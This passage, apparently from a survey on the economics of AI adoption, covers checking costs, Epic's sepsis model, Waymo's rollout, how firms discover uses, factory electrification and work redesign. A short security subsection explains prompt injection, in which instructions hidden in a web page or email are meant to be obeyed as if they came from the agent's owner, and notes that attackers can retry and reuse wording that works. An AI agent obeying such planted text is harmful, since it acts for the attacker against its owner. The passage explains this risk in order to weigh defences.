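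Firms can lower the cost by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that use a model's confidence to decide when it should decline to answer or pass the case to a person. These methods depend on telling likely failures from likely successes, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues found had not clearly improved on GAIA. The survey also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A short trial will probably miss the catastrophic ones, so a firm that estimates L from its trial will usually set it too low.

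Programmers took up AI early partly because they can check its work with relatively little effort. They review the code before it takes effect, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with making coding assistants widely usable despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a good assistant to someone who reads its work, even if it is too unreliable to run unattended.

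### Security

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but attackers can also cause errors deliberately. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its owner. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests, so an agent with a high reliability score may still be easy to manipulate.

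A failure rate that is acceptable with honest customers can be too high when someone is trying to exploit it. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email works once in 100 attempts. An attacker who sends 300 of these emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, and can then reuse the wording that worked.

The firm can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, for example by letting it read bookings but not change them, or by requiring an employee to approve every payment. But each restriction reduces the time the agent saves. Caution about security can therefore keep an agent in a minor role even when it does the ordinary work well.

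### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, released a model that repeatedly scored every patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff to high scores. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

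Researchers judge a sepsis prediction model by the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% for its model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a team there found 63% when it tested the model on its own hospital's records from 2018 and 2019. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined several outside tests and found a similar 65%.

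*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research, reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan involved sepsis. The tool missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight people to find one case.

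Epic's figures were not false, but the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, that measured how much this mattered. The model reached 87% when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, including those made too late to help. That fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors request when they suspect infection.

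The first version was a simple statistical formula, but a more powerful model trained on the same records would probably have picked up the same clues. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a more flexible method and lets each hospital tune the model to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version scored 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original at the same sites. It still scored 80% to 90% on predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so Epic had largely fixed the timing problem.

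The new version still has to be tuned locally. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 on a 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases.

Checking also still takes a lot of work. Staff at the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. It found six false alerts for every true one when it used each patient's highest score, and 24 when it judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience. Nurses who get that many false alarms may stop responding to the real ones.

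Outside researchers first published a test of the second version across several health systems in 2026, eight years after the first version went on sale. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether its alerts save lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Self-driving cars

DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars have been in development for more than two decades, although Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar feedback loop in both. Better software lets a company drive its cars in more varied conditions, which produces new data for improving the software. But unlike a bad chess move, a driving mistake can kill someone, so the company has to show that the car is safe enough in one setting before it moves to the next.

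Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expands in stages. In Dallas, it began in February 2026 by offering rides to people from an interest list, and it carried nearly 150,000 of them before opening to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Passengers there still couldn't ride on freeways, because Waymo first had to test its cars on those roads without a driver.

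Wider deployment matters partly because it exposes rare faults. Waymo's cars now cover about 50 million driverless miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). A fault that occurs once every 5 million miles would appear about ten times a quarter in that fleet, but only once every 15 months on average in a pilot that drove a million miles a quarter.

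Driving into closed freeway lanes was a fault of this kind. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, after several cars entered sections closed for construction, and began returning in late July, according to *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026). Between those dates, it recalled more than 3,800 cars because of at least 13 such incidents, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports.

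In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, again because some had entered closed freeway lanes. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of the month Waymo had no final fix for the freeway fault and was keeping its cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). There were very few incidents for a fleet of that size, but a car driving at speed into a construction zone could kill workers, so in the checking formula e was very small and L was very large.

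Waymo still grew quickly elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in February and operated in 15 cities by late October. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that it gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Its reported collisions there, which include any contact, however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest in seven quarters of comparable data.

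People still supervise these cars from a distance. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The expansion is also expensive. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Software agents can go through parts of this loop much faster than cars can. An airline can replay thousands of old refund requests overnight without paying out any refunds, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. People who expect rapid progress often point to coding, because developers can improve an agent's coding without waiting for customers to use it. But old refund requests do not show how customers will behave once they learn what the agent accepts. To find out, the airline has to let the agent deal with real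 customers, starting with refunds small enough that it can afford the mistakes.

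## How uses are discovered by many separate users

Some firms have a specific use for AI in mind, such as an airline that wants an agent to handle refunds, but most firms have not decided what to use AI for in most of their work. The maker of a language model does not know enough about a given firm to list the jobs the model could do profitably there. Users mostly find these uses themselves through decentralised discovery, meaning many separate trials by people who know their own work, with no central plan. How fast AI changes an industry therefore depends partly on how many trials firms make, how well they judge the results and how quickly successes spread.

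### Why the maker cannot list the uses

Inventors have often misjudged what their inventions were for. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's 1996 essay, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, gives several examples. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be useful mainly where wires could not go, such as between ships and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, were at first unwilling to patent the laser because they thought it had nothing to do with telephones. Lasers now carry telephone calls through glass fibre, though this was not possible until somebody made clear enough fibre. Rosenberg chose striking cases, so they do not show how often inventors are wrong.

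The economist Timothy Bresnahan, who co-wrote the paper that popularised the term "general-purpose technology", has also studied how inventions come to be reused. He emphasises what the inventor knows at the time of invention. A firm usually knows its own technical needs but few of anyone else's, so the more industries a technology can serve, the less of its eventual value the inventor can foresee.

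*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which argued against central economic planning, explained why nobody can easily collect this knowledge in one place. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but thought that much useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who has no special knowledge of engineering, but makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty and filling them.

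A planner who asked for this information would receive it as statistics, and Hayek argued that statistics leave out details that matter. Counting ships requires treating them as alike and ignoring differences in location and quality that may determine whether a particular voyage is worthwhile. He concluded that such decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's argument needs an extra step to apply to AI, because he was mainly concerned with how people use resources whose purposes they already know. In his account, prices give people making local decisions the information they need about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn why. But an insurer can't learn from prices that another insurer has found a good use for a language model. Hayek explains why discovery has to involve users, but not how one user's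 discovery reaches other users.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, treated the same difficulty as a cost, calling information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the people who need it in a form they can use. Suppose an insurer's claims staff can recognise a suspicious claim but cannot fully explain how. To let a software company automate the job, the insurer would have to lend it those staff for months. Giving the staff a language model to try costs much less. Invention tends to happen at the user's workplace when a tool is easier to move than the knowledge of where to use it.

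In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel found that users developed about three quarters of the improvements to scientific instruments that he studied. The share is probably lower in most industries, where fewer users can build their own equipment than in science. Language models narrow this difference because they follow instructions in ordinary language, so a claims handler can adapt one without being an engineer.

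Coding assistants fit this pattern even though AI companies identified that use early and built products for it, because the makers were also users. People at AI companies write software themselves, but they know much less about handling insurance claims.

### Co-invention by computer users

The classic study of co-invention concerns large organisations deciding whether to replace their mainframes, the central computers that ran payrolls, bank accounts and airline reservations. In the late 1980s, suppliers began to offer client/server systems, which divide this work between personal computers on employees' desks and shared machines on a network. They promised the power of a mainframe with the ease of a personal computer, and technologists expected a reasonably quick changeover. The sales and market value of mainframe makers fell sharply. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and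 in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) examines why users still took so long to switch.

Surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States tracked each site as it first tried client/server technology, moved its main work over and removed its last mainframe. At first, mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing, but more slowly.

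Sites moved slowly when their applications were complex or peculiar to the organisation, because they had to invent more for themselves. Software they could buy did little to reduce this work. The data did not support the popular explanations at the time, which were that suppliers had trapped their customers, that computing departments were protecting their own positions, or that buyers had misjudged what the technology was worth. Bresnahan and Greenstein's evidence is indirect, because they had to infer the cost of co-invention from features of each site. But they tested several explanations on the same data, which is rare in accounts of slow adoption.

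Differences between users also slow discovery, because they make one organisation's solution less useful to the next. In a 1996 interview with Stanford News, Bresnahan predicted that finding the best uses of computers would take longer than it had for electric motors, because office work varies more than factory work. He said that making aeroplanes and making bicycles are more alike than Wal-Mart and Stanford are.

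Firms now have to invent uses for AI in the same way. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of records from KPMG's past software projects. The assistant could then draw on what had gone wrong before and which changes had been safe. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they do not have the archive. SAP could not have supplied this use as a finished product, because much of the work was deciding which of KPMG's documents to include.

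The KPMG figures come from a collection of documented successes, so they do not show what a typical firm would gain. Castellacci also cites a 2025 study by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Pai-Ling Yin, which found that novel co-invention is rare but more valuable than small adaptations of existing uses. If the same is true of AI, a few discoveries will account for much of its value, and counting the many firms that use it to draft emails is a poor way to measure progress toward those discoveries.

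### From one trial to common practice

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage company retypes drivers' delivery notes into the billing system every evening. She thinks a language model might be able to read them and tries one on a week's notes. The model confuses customers with similar names, but once she gives it a customer list, it makes fewer mistakes than she does. She keeps using it, her manager introduces it at the other depots, and a colleague who moves to a rival company takes the idea there.

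The discovery could have failed at any of these steps. The dispatcher might never have learned that models can read handwriting, or might have lacked permission to upload the notes. The result is also hard to judge because a first trial often understates what a use is worth. Wharton Generative AI Labs (2026) interviewed people at 20 video game studios about how they use AI. A product manager at one studio cut the failure rate of AI data queries from 70–80% to 5% over several months, as the studio built up shared documents for the AI to use. A manager who judged this use after a week would almost certainly have dropped it.

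Discovery can start with workers or with management. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in some firms in the Census supplement, only the workers used AI, while others had adopted it for a business function but their workers did not use it in their own tasks. This fits with use spreading both up from workers and down from managers. However, the supplement covers a single period, so it cannot show which came first in firms that had both.

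The people who experiment most may have little say over which uses their firm keeps. Chatterji and colleagues found that, on organisations' OpenAI accounts, early-career employees sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing and communications workers sent more than executives. A junior employee may find a good use that needs approval from a senior manager who has not tried anything similar.

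### The arithmetic of parallel trials

Suppose each trial of a new use independently succeeds with probability p = 1%. A firm that runs one trial a month needs 1/p = 100 trials on average to succeed, which takes more than eight years. If n firms each run one trial in the same month, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Firms making one trial each | Chance of at least one success |
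|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 500 | 99% |

Parallel trials save time, but they do not make discovery cheaper, because each success still takes 100 trials on average. The time saving depends on firms trying different things. If success depends only on the idea, and 200 firms try 20 different ideas between them, the chance of at least one success is 18%, the same as if 20 firms each tried a different idea.

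A single laboratory with 200 teams would also have an 87% chance, so the arithmetic alone does not favour separate firms over a central search. The case for decentralised discovery is that users choose better trials. If people who know the work can pick ideas that succeed 3% of the time, they need only 33 trials on average to get a success. A central search, including one run by AI, would have to match that knowledge or run many more trials.

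Besides adding speed, copying tests whether the original success was real. Suppose firms recognise 80% of good uses but also mistake 5% of bad ones for good. If 200 trials include two good uses on average, firms will recognise 1.6 of them and mistake about ten bad uses for good, so only 14% of the apparent successes are real. If another firm tries each apparent success and makes independent errors at the same rates, 72% of those that pass both trials are real. An industry in which firms copy one another and drop what doesn't work can therefore identify good uses more reliably than a single trial can.

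### Why firms make too few trials

A firm that pays for an experiment bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit if they can copy the result. Suppose a successful use is worth $2 million to each of 200 firms, a trial costs $10,000 and 1% of trials succeed. A trial is worth $20,000 on average to a firm acting alone, so the firm should run it.

Now suppose the firms can copy each other's successes at no cost. If the other 199 all run a trial, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. A firm's own trial matters only if all the others fail, which reduces its value to about $2,700. That is less than the trial costs, so the firm does better to wait. A trial is worth its cost to a firm only if it expects fewer than 69 others to run one. If only 69 firms run trials, the chance of a discovery falls from 87% to 50%. Yet for the industry as a whole, even the 200th trial would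 be worth about $540,000, or 54 times its cost.

In practice, copying takes time and money, and the first firm to succeed gains a lead, so firms have more reason to experiment than they do in this example. Many trials of AI also take so little time and money that waiting for others makes little sense. A dispatcher can find out in minutes whether a chatbot can read a delivery note. Firms have more reason to wait when a trial means rebuilding how they handle claims or refunds, or when the technology is still changing. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that some computer users waited until client/server systems had matured, and a firm today may hope that the next model will make an expensive experiment unnecessary.

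Secrecy gives firms more reason to experiment but slows the spread of what they find. If the successful firm in the example tells nobody, every other firm has to repeat the search at an average cost of $1 million. If it publishes its success, the others pay only for copying it. But firms have less reason to search when others can copy what they find, so faster copying can reduce the number of discoveries.

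Firms have little reason to publish their failures. Suppliers advertise the customers whose costs fell and leave out those who gave up, so managers who read the case studies will overestimate the chance of success. Firms also repeat trials that have already failed elsewhere. With AI, some of this repetition is useful, because a use that failed with last year's model may work with this year's.

Workers can have reasons to hide successful uses of AI. An employee who uses AI to finish a two-hour report in 20 minutes gains free time by keeping quiet. Telling the manager could bring more work, a smaller team or trouble for breaking the firm's rules on software. If the employee says nothing, only that employee benefits from the discovery. Such hiding could explain some of the AI use by workers in firms that have not adopted it, though it is also possible that managers never asked.

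Makers and users can also hold each other back. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that a better general-purpose technology makes users' inventing more productive, while more inventing by users makes it more profitable to improve the technology. Suppose an AI company could build a hospital version of its product for $5 million, and hospitals would have to spend $8 million working out new procedures for it. Together these investments would yield $20 million, split equally between the company and the hospitals, but either would be worthless without the other. Both sides would profit if both invested, yet each may wait for the other to go first.

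A firm promise from either side could end the waiting in that example. But suppose the hospitals' cost is $12 million. The project is still worthwhile overall, since it costs $17 million and yields $20 million, but the hospitals would receive only $10 million. They will refuse even if they are sure the AI company will invest, unless it gives them a larger share of the $20 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if makers and users deal only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late".

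AI companies have improved their general models without waiting for most users to find uses for them, so the problem is probably less serious for these models than it was for some earlier technologies. It is more serious for specialised versions, whose makers need to know that enough hospitals or insurers will change their procedures.

### Learning from other firms

If firms learn uses from one another, AI should spread along the connections between them. Dahlke and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, looked for this pattern in company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They used a language model to identify firms that had adopted AI and mapped the hyperlinks among more than 380,000 firms. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if they were in regions or industries where AI expertise was concentrated, or were linked to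 organisations with deep knowledge of it. The adopters formed a rather closed cluster, which may make it harder for AI to reach firms outside it.

Staff who change jobs probably also spread AI knowledge, especially tacit knowledge. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that this movement of skilled staff may be an important channel and that researchers have paid it too little attention.

Patterns like these cannot prove that firms learn from their neighbours. Software companies in the same city do similar work for similar customers, so they might adopt AI at the same time without ever communicating. Researchers can settle this with an experiment in which they choose at random which firms hear about others' uses.

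Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran such an experiment with 515 startups and reported the results in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). They use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm. The startups were in an online training programme that the business school INSEAD ran in autumn 2025. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that about half already had a product or customers, and about a third had revenue.

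All the startups received the same AI tools, about $25,000 worth of credits and services, and three hours of technical training a week. The researchers randomly assigned each startup to one of two weekly one-hour workshops. The 260 control firms studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to identify customers. The 255 treated firms studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers and another that used AI to build several prototypes at once.

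| Outcome over about ten weeks | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (2.7 extra per firm) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% lower (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No difference |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages, which suggests that founders find those uses without help. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup in the study that built a system to classify bids, check that they followed the rules and set their prices. The startup hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000.

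These results are hard to explain with a pure threshold model, in which each firm already knows what it would gain. Firms that had all the tools and training still found more uses after hearing what others had done. The workshops took only an hour a week, so knowledge of other firms' uses was apparently valuable and scarce.

The increase in uses is better supported than the increase in revenue. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the plan Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered as the programme began, lists the number of uses as a main outcome and revenue as a secondary one. Founders reported their uses every week. Two people independently checked each report for validity and duplicates, and a third settled disagreements. But the workshops also explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across their firms, so treated founders may have been more inclined to report a use, or may have tried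 harder because of the encouragement rather than the examples.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. *The Mapping Problem*, a set of reader's notes on the study by the writer thinkingaides, cites a chart in which 46.6% of treated firms and 48.1% of control firms had any revenue. These figures probably describe the end of the programme, since only about a third of firms had revenue at the start. If so, the workshops did not help more firms start earning revenue. The average rose because a minority earned much more, so it could change considerably in a second experiment. The notes also point out that the researchers did not measure the quality of the work, so some of the extra tasks may have been done badly.

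Buteau cites an estimate that each additional use raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 uses, that comes to 1.87 times, almost exactly the overall effect, so the estimate is the main result expressed per use and adds no separate evidence. It also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses, but they may also have given founders better business ideas.

The fall in capital sought has a similar weakness, because it measures what founders said they wanted to raise. Treated founders may have asked for less because they needed less, or because they had just studied a company in the workshops that had used AI to put off its need for venture capital.

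It is also unclear how much of the effect would carry over to established firms. *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the programme selected its startups for high growth and that their incentives and resources may differ from those of a manufacturer, a retailer or a public agency. Large firms may have more undiscovered uses because they do more kinds of work. But a startup founder who hears about a better way to bill customers can adopt it that week, while a manager in a large firm first has to persuade the people whose work would change.

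## Learning within firms and reorganising work

A firm that has found a good use for AI may still earn little from it for years, because its jobs, approvals and equipment fit the old way of working. The electrification of American factories is the standard example. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, but the factory layouts that took full advantage of them became common only in the 1920s.

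### The electrification of factories

In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity to explain why rapid innovation in computing had brought disappointingly slow gains in measured productivity. The History News Network, retelling David's argument, notes that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

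In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, with leather belts running down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

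At first, factory owners put large electric motors where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and floor plan. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so they could run one department while another stood idle. The last stage was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and no shafts were needed to connect them. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it became the usual method only around the 1920s.

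Saving energy was a minor benefit of electrifying factories. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved at most about 0.75% of those costs. Unit drive let owners place machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Cranes could travel through the space that shafts and belts had filled, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Manufacturers who reported their results to engineering societies had probably done better than average.

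The table sets electricity's share of the power that drove machinery beside two productivity indexes that Devine reprints, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity took over half of the power supply, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year. It grew by 5.6% a year in the 1920s, as unit drive spread. That timing fits the view that the gains came more from new layouts than from the motors, but a lot else changed in the 1920s. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* points to new limits on immigration, which made workers more expensive and gave owners more reason to use them well. *Gains from factory electrification*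 (Damron, 2025) cites estimates, one of them David's, that electrification accounted for a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs combined).

Owners were slow partly because they had to learn what electricity was good for. Engineers first saw it as a way to bring power to the factory, then as a way to distribute power inside it, and only later as a way to raise output. Owners also had good reasons to wait. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Tool makers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. Cheap mains electricity also arrived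 late. Manufacturers bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

The forty-year delay therefore overstates how long the learning took. If electricity's share of factory power followed the contagion equation, its slope was about 0.14, which implies 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. The Census figures for AI imply about nine years for the same rise, but they measure how widely AI is used, not how heavily, as the electricity figures do. A firm adopting AI does not have to wait for a power grid or buy new lathes, but it is harder to see where work is piling up in an office than on a factory floor.

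### Cotton mills in North Carolina

Damron used state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 to estimate whether electrification made individual factories more productive, which national totals cannot show. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. To allow for lasting differences between mills, Damron compared the change in each mill's output after it electrified with the change at mills that had not switched. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10%. More machinery and horsepower per worker explained little of this, since total factor productivity rose by 9%.

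Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Devine's account, in which old equipment limited what owners could do with motors.

The comparison of full and partial electrification is weaker evidence than the before-and-after estimate, because it compares different mills. Damron also knew only which sources of power a mill used, not how it arranged its machines. A mill that ran entirely on electricity may still have used one large motor to drive its machines through overhead shafts.

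### Speeding up one step of a process

Office tasks depend on one another, much as machines driven by a shared line shaft did. An insurer, for example, might have ten clerks who draft decisions on claims and two supervisors who check every draft. Each decision takes 60 minutes to draft and 12 to check, so in an eight-hour day the clerks can draft 80 and the supervisors can check 80. The insurer always has more claims waiting, and it buys an AI tool that halves the drafting time.

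| Arrangement | Drafts possible per day | Checks possible per day | Decisions issued per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| AI halves drafting time, nothing else changes | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| One clerk becomes a third checker | 144 | 120 | 120 |
| Clerks check one another's simple claims | 133 | 200 | 133 |

The last row assumes that 60% of claims are simple and that a clerk can check each of these in 10 minutes, so supervisors check only the other 40%. The AI tool is the same in the last three rows, but it raises output only when the insurer changes who checks the drafts. If supervisors still check every draft and need 15 minutes for an AI-assisted one because they trust it less, output falls to 64.

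An insurer that did not want more output could issue the same 80 decisions with five clerks. AI can therefore cut costs without any redesign of the work, provided the firm dismisses the spare clerks or has other work for them. If it keeps all ten clerks on drafting, it will pay for the tool and only accumulate unchecked drafts.

Redesign takes longer than it appears to from the table. The insurer has to decide which claims count as simple, train clerks to check them, and persuade its auditors that a clerk may approve a payment. Output may fall while it does this, and productivity statistics often leave out that loss.

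### How users improve with practice

Individual users also need time to get good at working with AI. A common model of practice assumes that the time a task takes falls by a fixed percentage whenever the number of repetitions doubles. If the first attempt takes T₁ minutes, attempt n takes

Tₙ = T₁ × n⁻ᵇ,

where b is about 0.32 if each doubling saves 20%.

A report might take 40 minutes without AI and 60 minutes on the first attempt with it. The second attempt takes 48 minutes, the third 42 and the fourth 38, so AI first saves time on the fourth report. As times keep falling, the user recovers the 30 minutes lost on the first three reports by the ninth. That is eight weeks after starting if the report is weekly, but two years if it is quarterly, by which time a new model may have made some of the practice useless.

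Some gains come much faster. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026), a review of research on how firms use scarce resources, suggests that the assistant helped newer agents draw on established knowledge.

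The employer did not have to redesign much to get this gain, because an agent who answers one customer faster can take the next one sooner. In the insurer's drafting department, the same 15% would only have lengthened the queue for checking. Choo notes that a similar tool would not help a scientist whose experiment has no funding. Gains in experiments on single tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much more a whole firm will produce.

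Comparing experienced users with new ones can also exaggerate how much people learn. Suppose that half of 100 new users succeed at 70% of their tasks and the other half at 40%, for an average of 55%, and that nobody ever improves. If 40 of the weaker users give up, those who remain average 65%, so experienced users look 10 points better than new ones. Researchers can avoid this by following the same people over time and including those who quit.

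### Absorptive capacity and management

A firm's ability to learn from outside depends on what it already knows. In a 1990 article that Choo reviews, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge. They had argued a year earlier that a company's own research both produces discoveries and helps the company understand discoveries made elsewhere. A firm that stops experimenting may therefore save money now but be unable to judge a supplier's claims later.

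The University of Michigan, for example, found the weakness in Epic's sepsis model because it had researchers who could test it. A small hospital with the same model would have had more trouble finding the problem.

Outside experts can make up for some of what a firm lacks. Choo cites research by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein on companies' early investments in advanced internet technology, which found that expertise in a firm's city could substitute for some of the firm's own. Electricity suppliers provided similar help. In 1905, according to Devine, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. An AI company that sends engineers to a customer provides much the same help, though the engineers still have to learn how that customer works.

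Knowledge does little for a firm unless its managers act on it. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found in *Americans Do IT Better* that American multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals there. European establishments also got more from their technology after an American company took them over, but not after another foreign multinational did. They attribute most of the American advantage to stricter practices in hiring, promotion, rewards and dismissal. American firms may have bought establishments that were about to improve anyway, but the comparison with other foreign buyers makes that less likely.

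*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger evidence that management itself raises productivity. It reports an experiment in which randomly chosen textile plants in India received free consulting. The new practices, which improved quality control and reduced inventory, raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The owners had not adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked information about them or doubted that they would work. The experiment shows that a firm can go without a profitable way of working for years while competitors elsewhere use it routinely. It did not involve a new technology, so it does not show how much good management adds to the gains from AI.

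### Who loses from a reorganisation

Some people in a firm may have good reasons to oppose a change that would benefit the firm as a whole. When the insurer moves one clerk from drafting to checking, its output rises by 50%, but the head of drafting loses a member of staff. If that manager's pay or standing depends on the size of the department, they will have little reason to suggest the move. The clerks may also suspect that the next improvement will eliminate their jobs.

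Managers may also resist letting go of their best people. Choo reports a study by Ingrid Haegele which found that managers who hoard talent discourage workers from applying for jobs elsewhere in the same firm. A manager whose most capable AI user wants to help another department would face the same temptation. The firm might then have enough skilled people but be unable to bring them together to redesign a process.

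In the North Carolina mills, electrification raised the pay of the best-paid men and women by roughly 3% to 5%, but the lowest-paid workers gained nothing. Mills also installed about 7% more spindles per employee. In the 1920s, textile workers complained about the "stretch-out", the pressure to tend more machines. Damron cannot tell whether the additional spindles made each job harder or whether better layouts had removed other work, such as carrying materials.

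Bresnahan and Greenstein's data on computer users did not support resistance as an explanation for slow adoption, though it is an easy one to give. Managers who warn that a redesign will fail may know more about the work than the people proposing it. A firm can test their objection by trying the redesign in one office, as long as the people who stand to lose from it do not run the trial.

### Earlier investments and the adoption of AI

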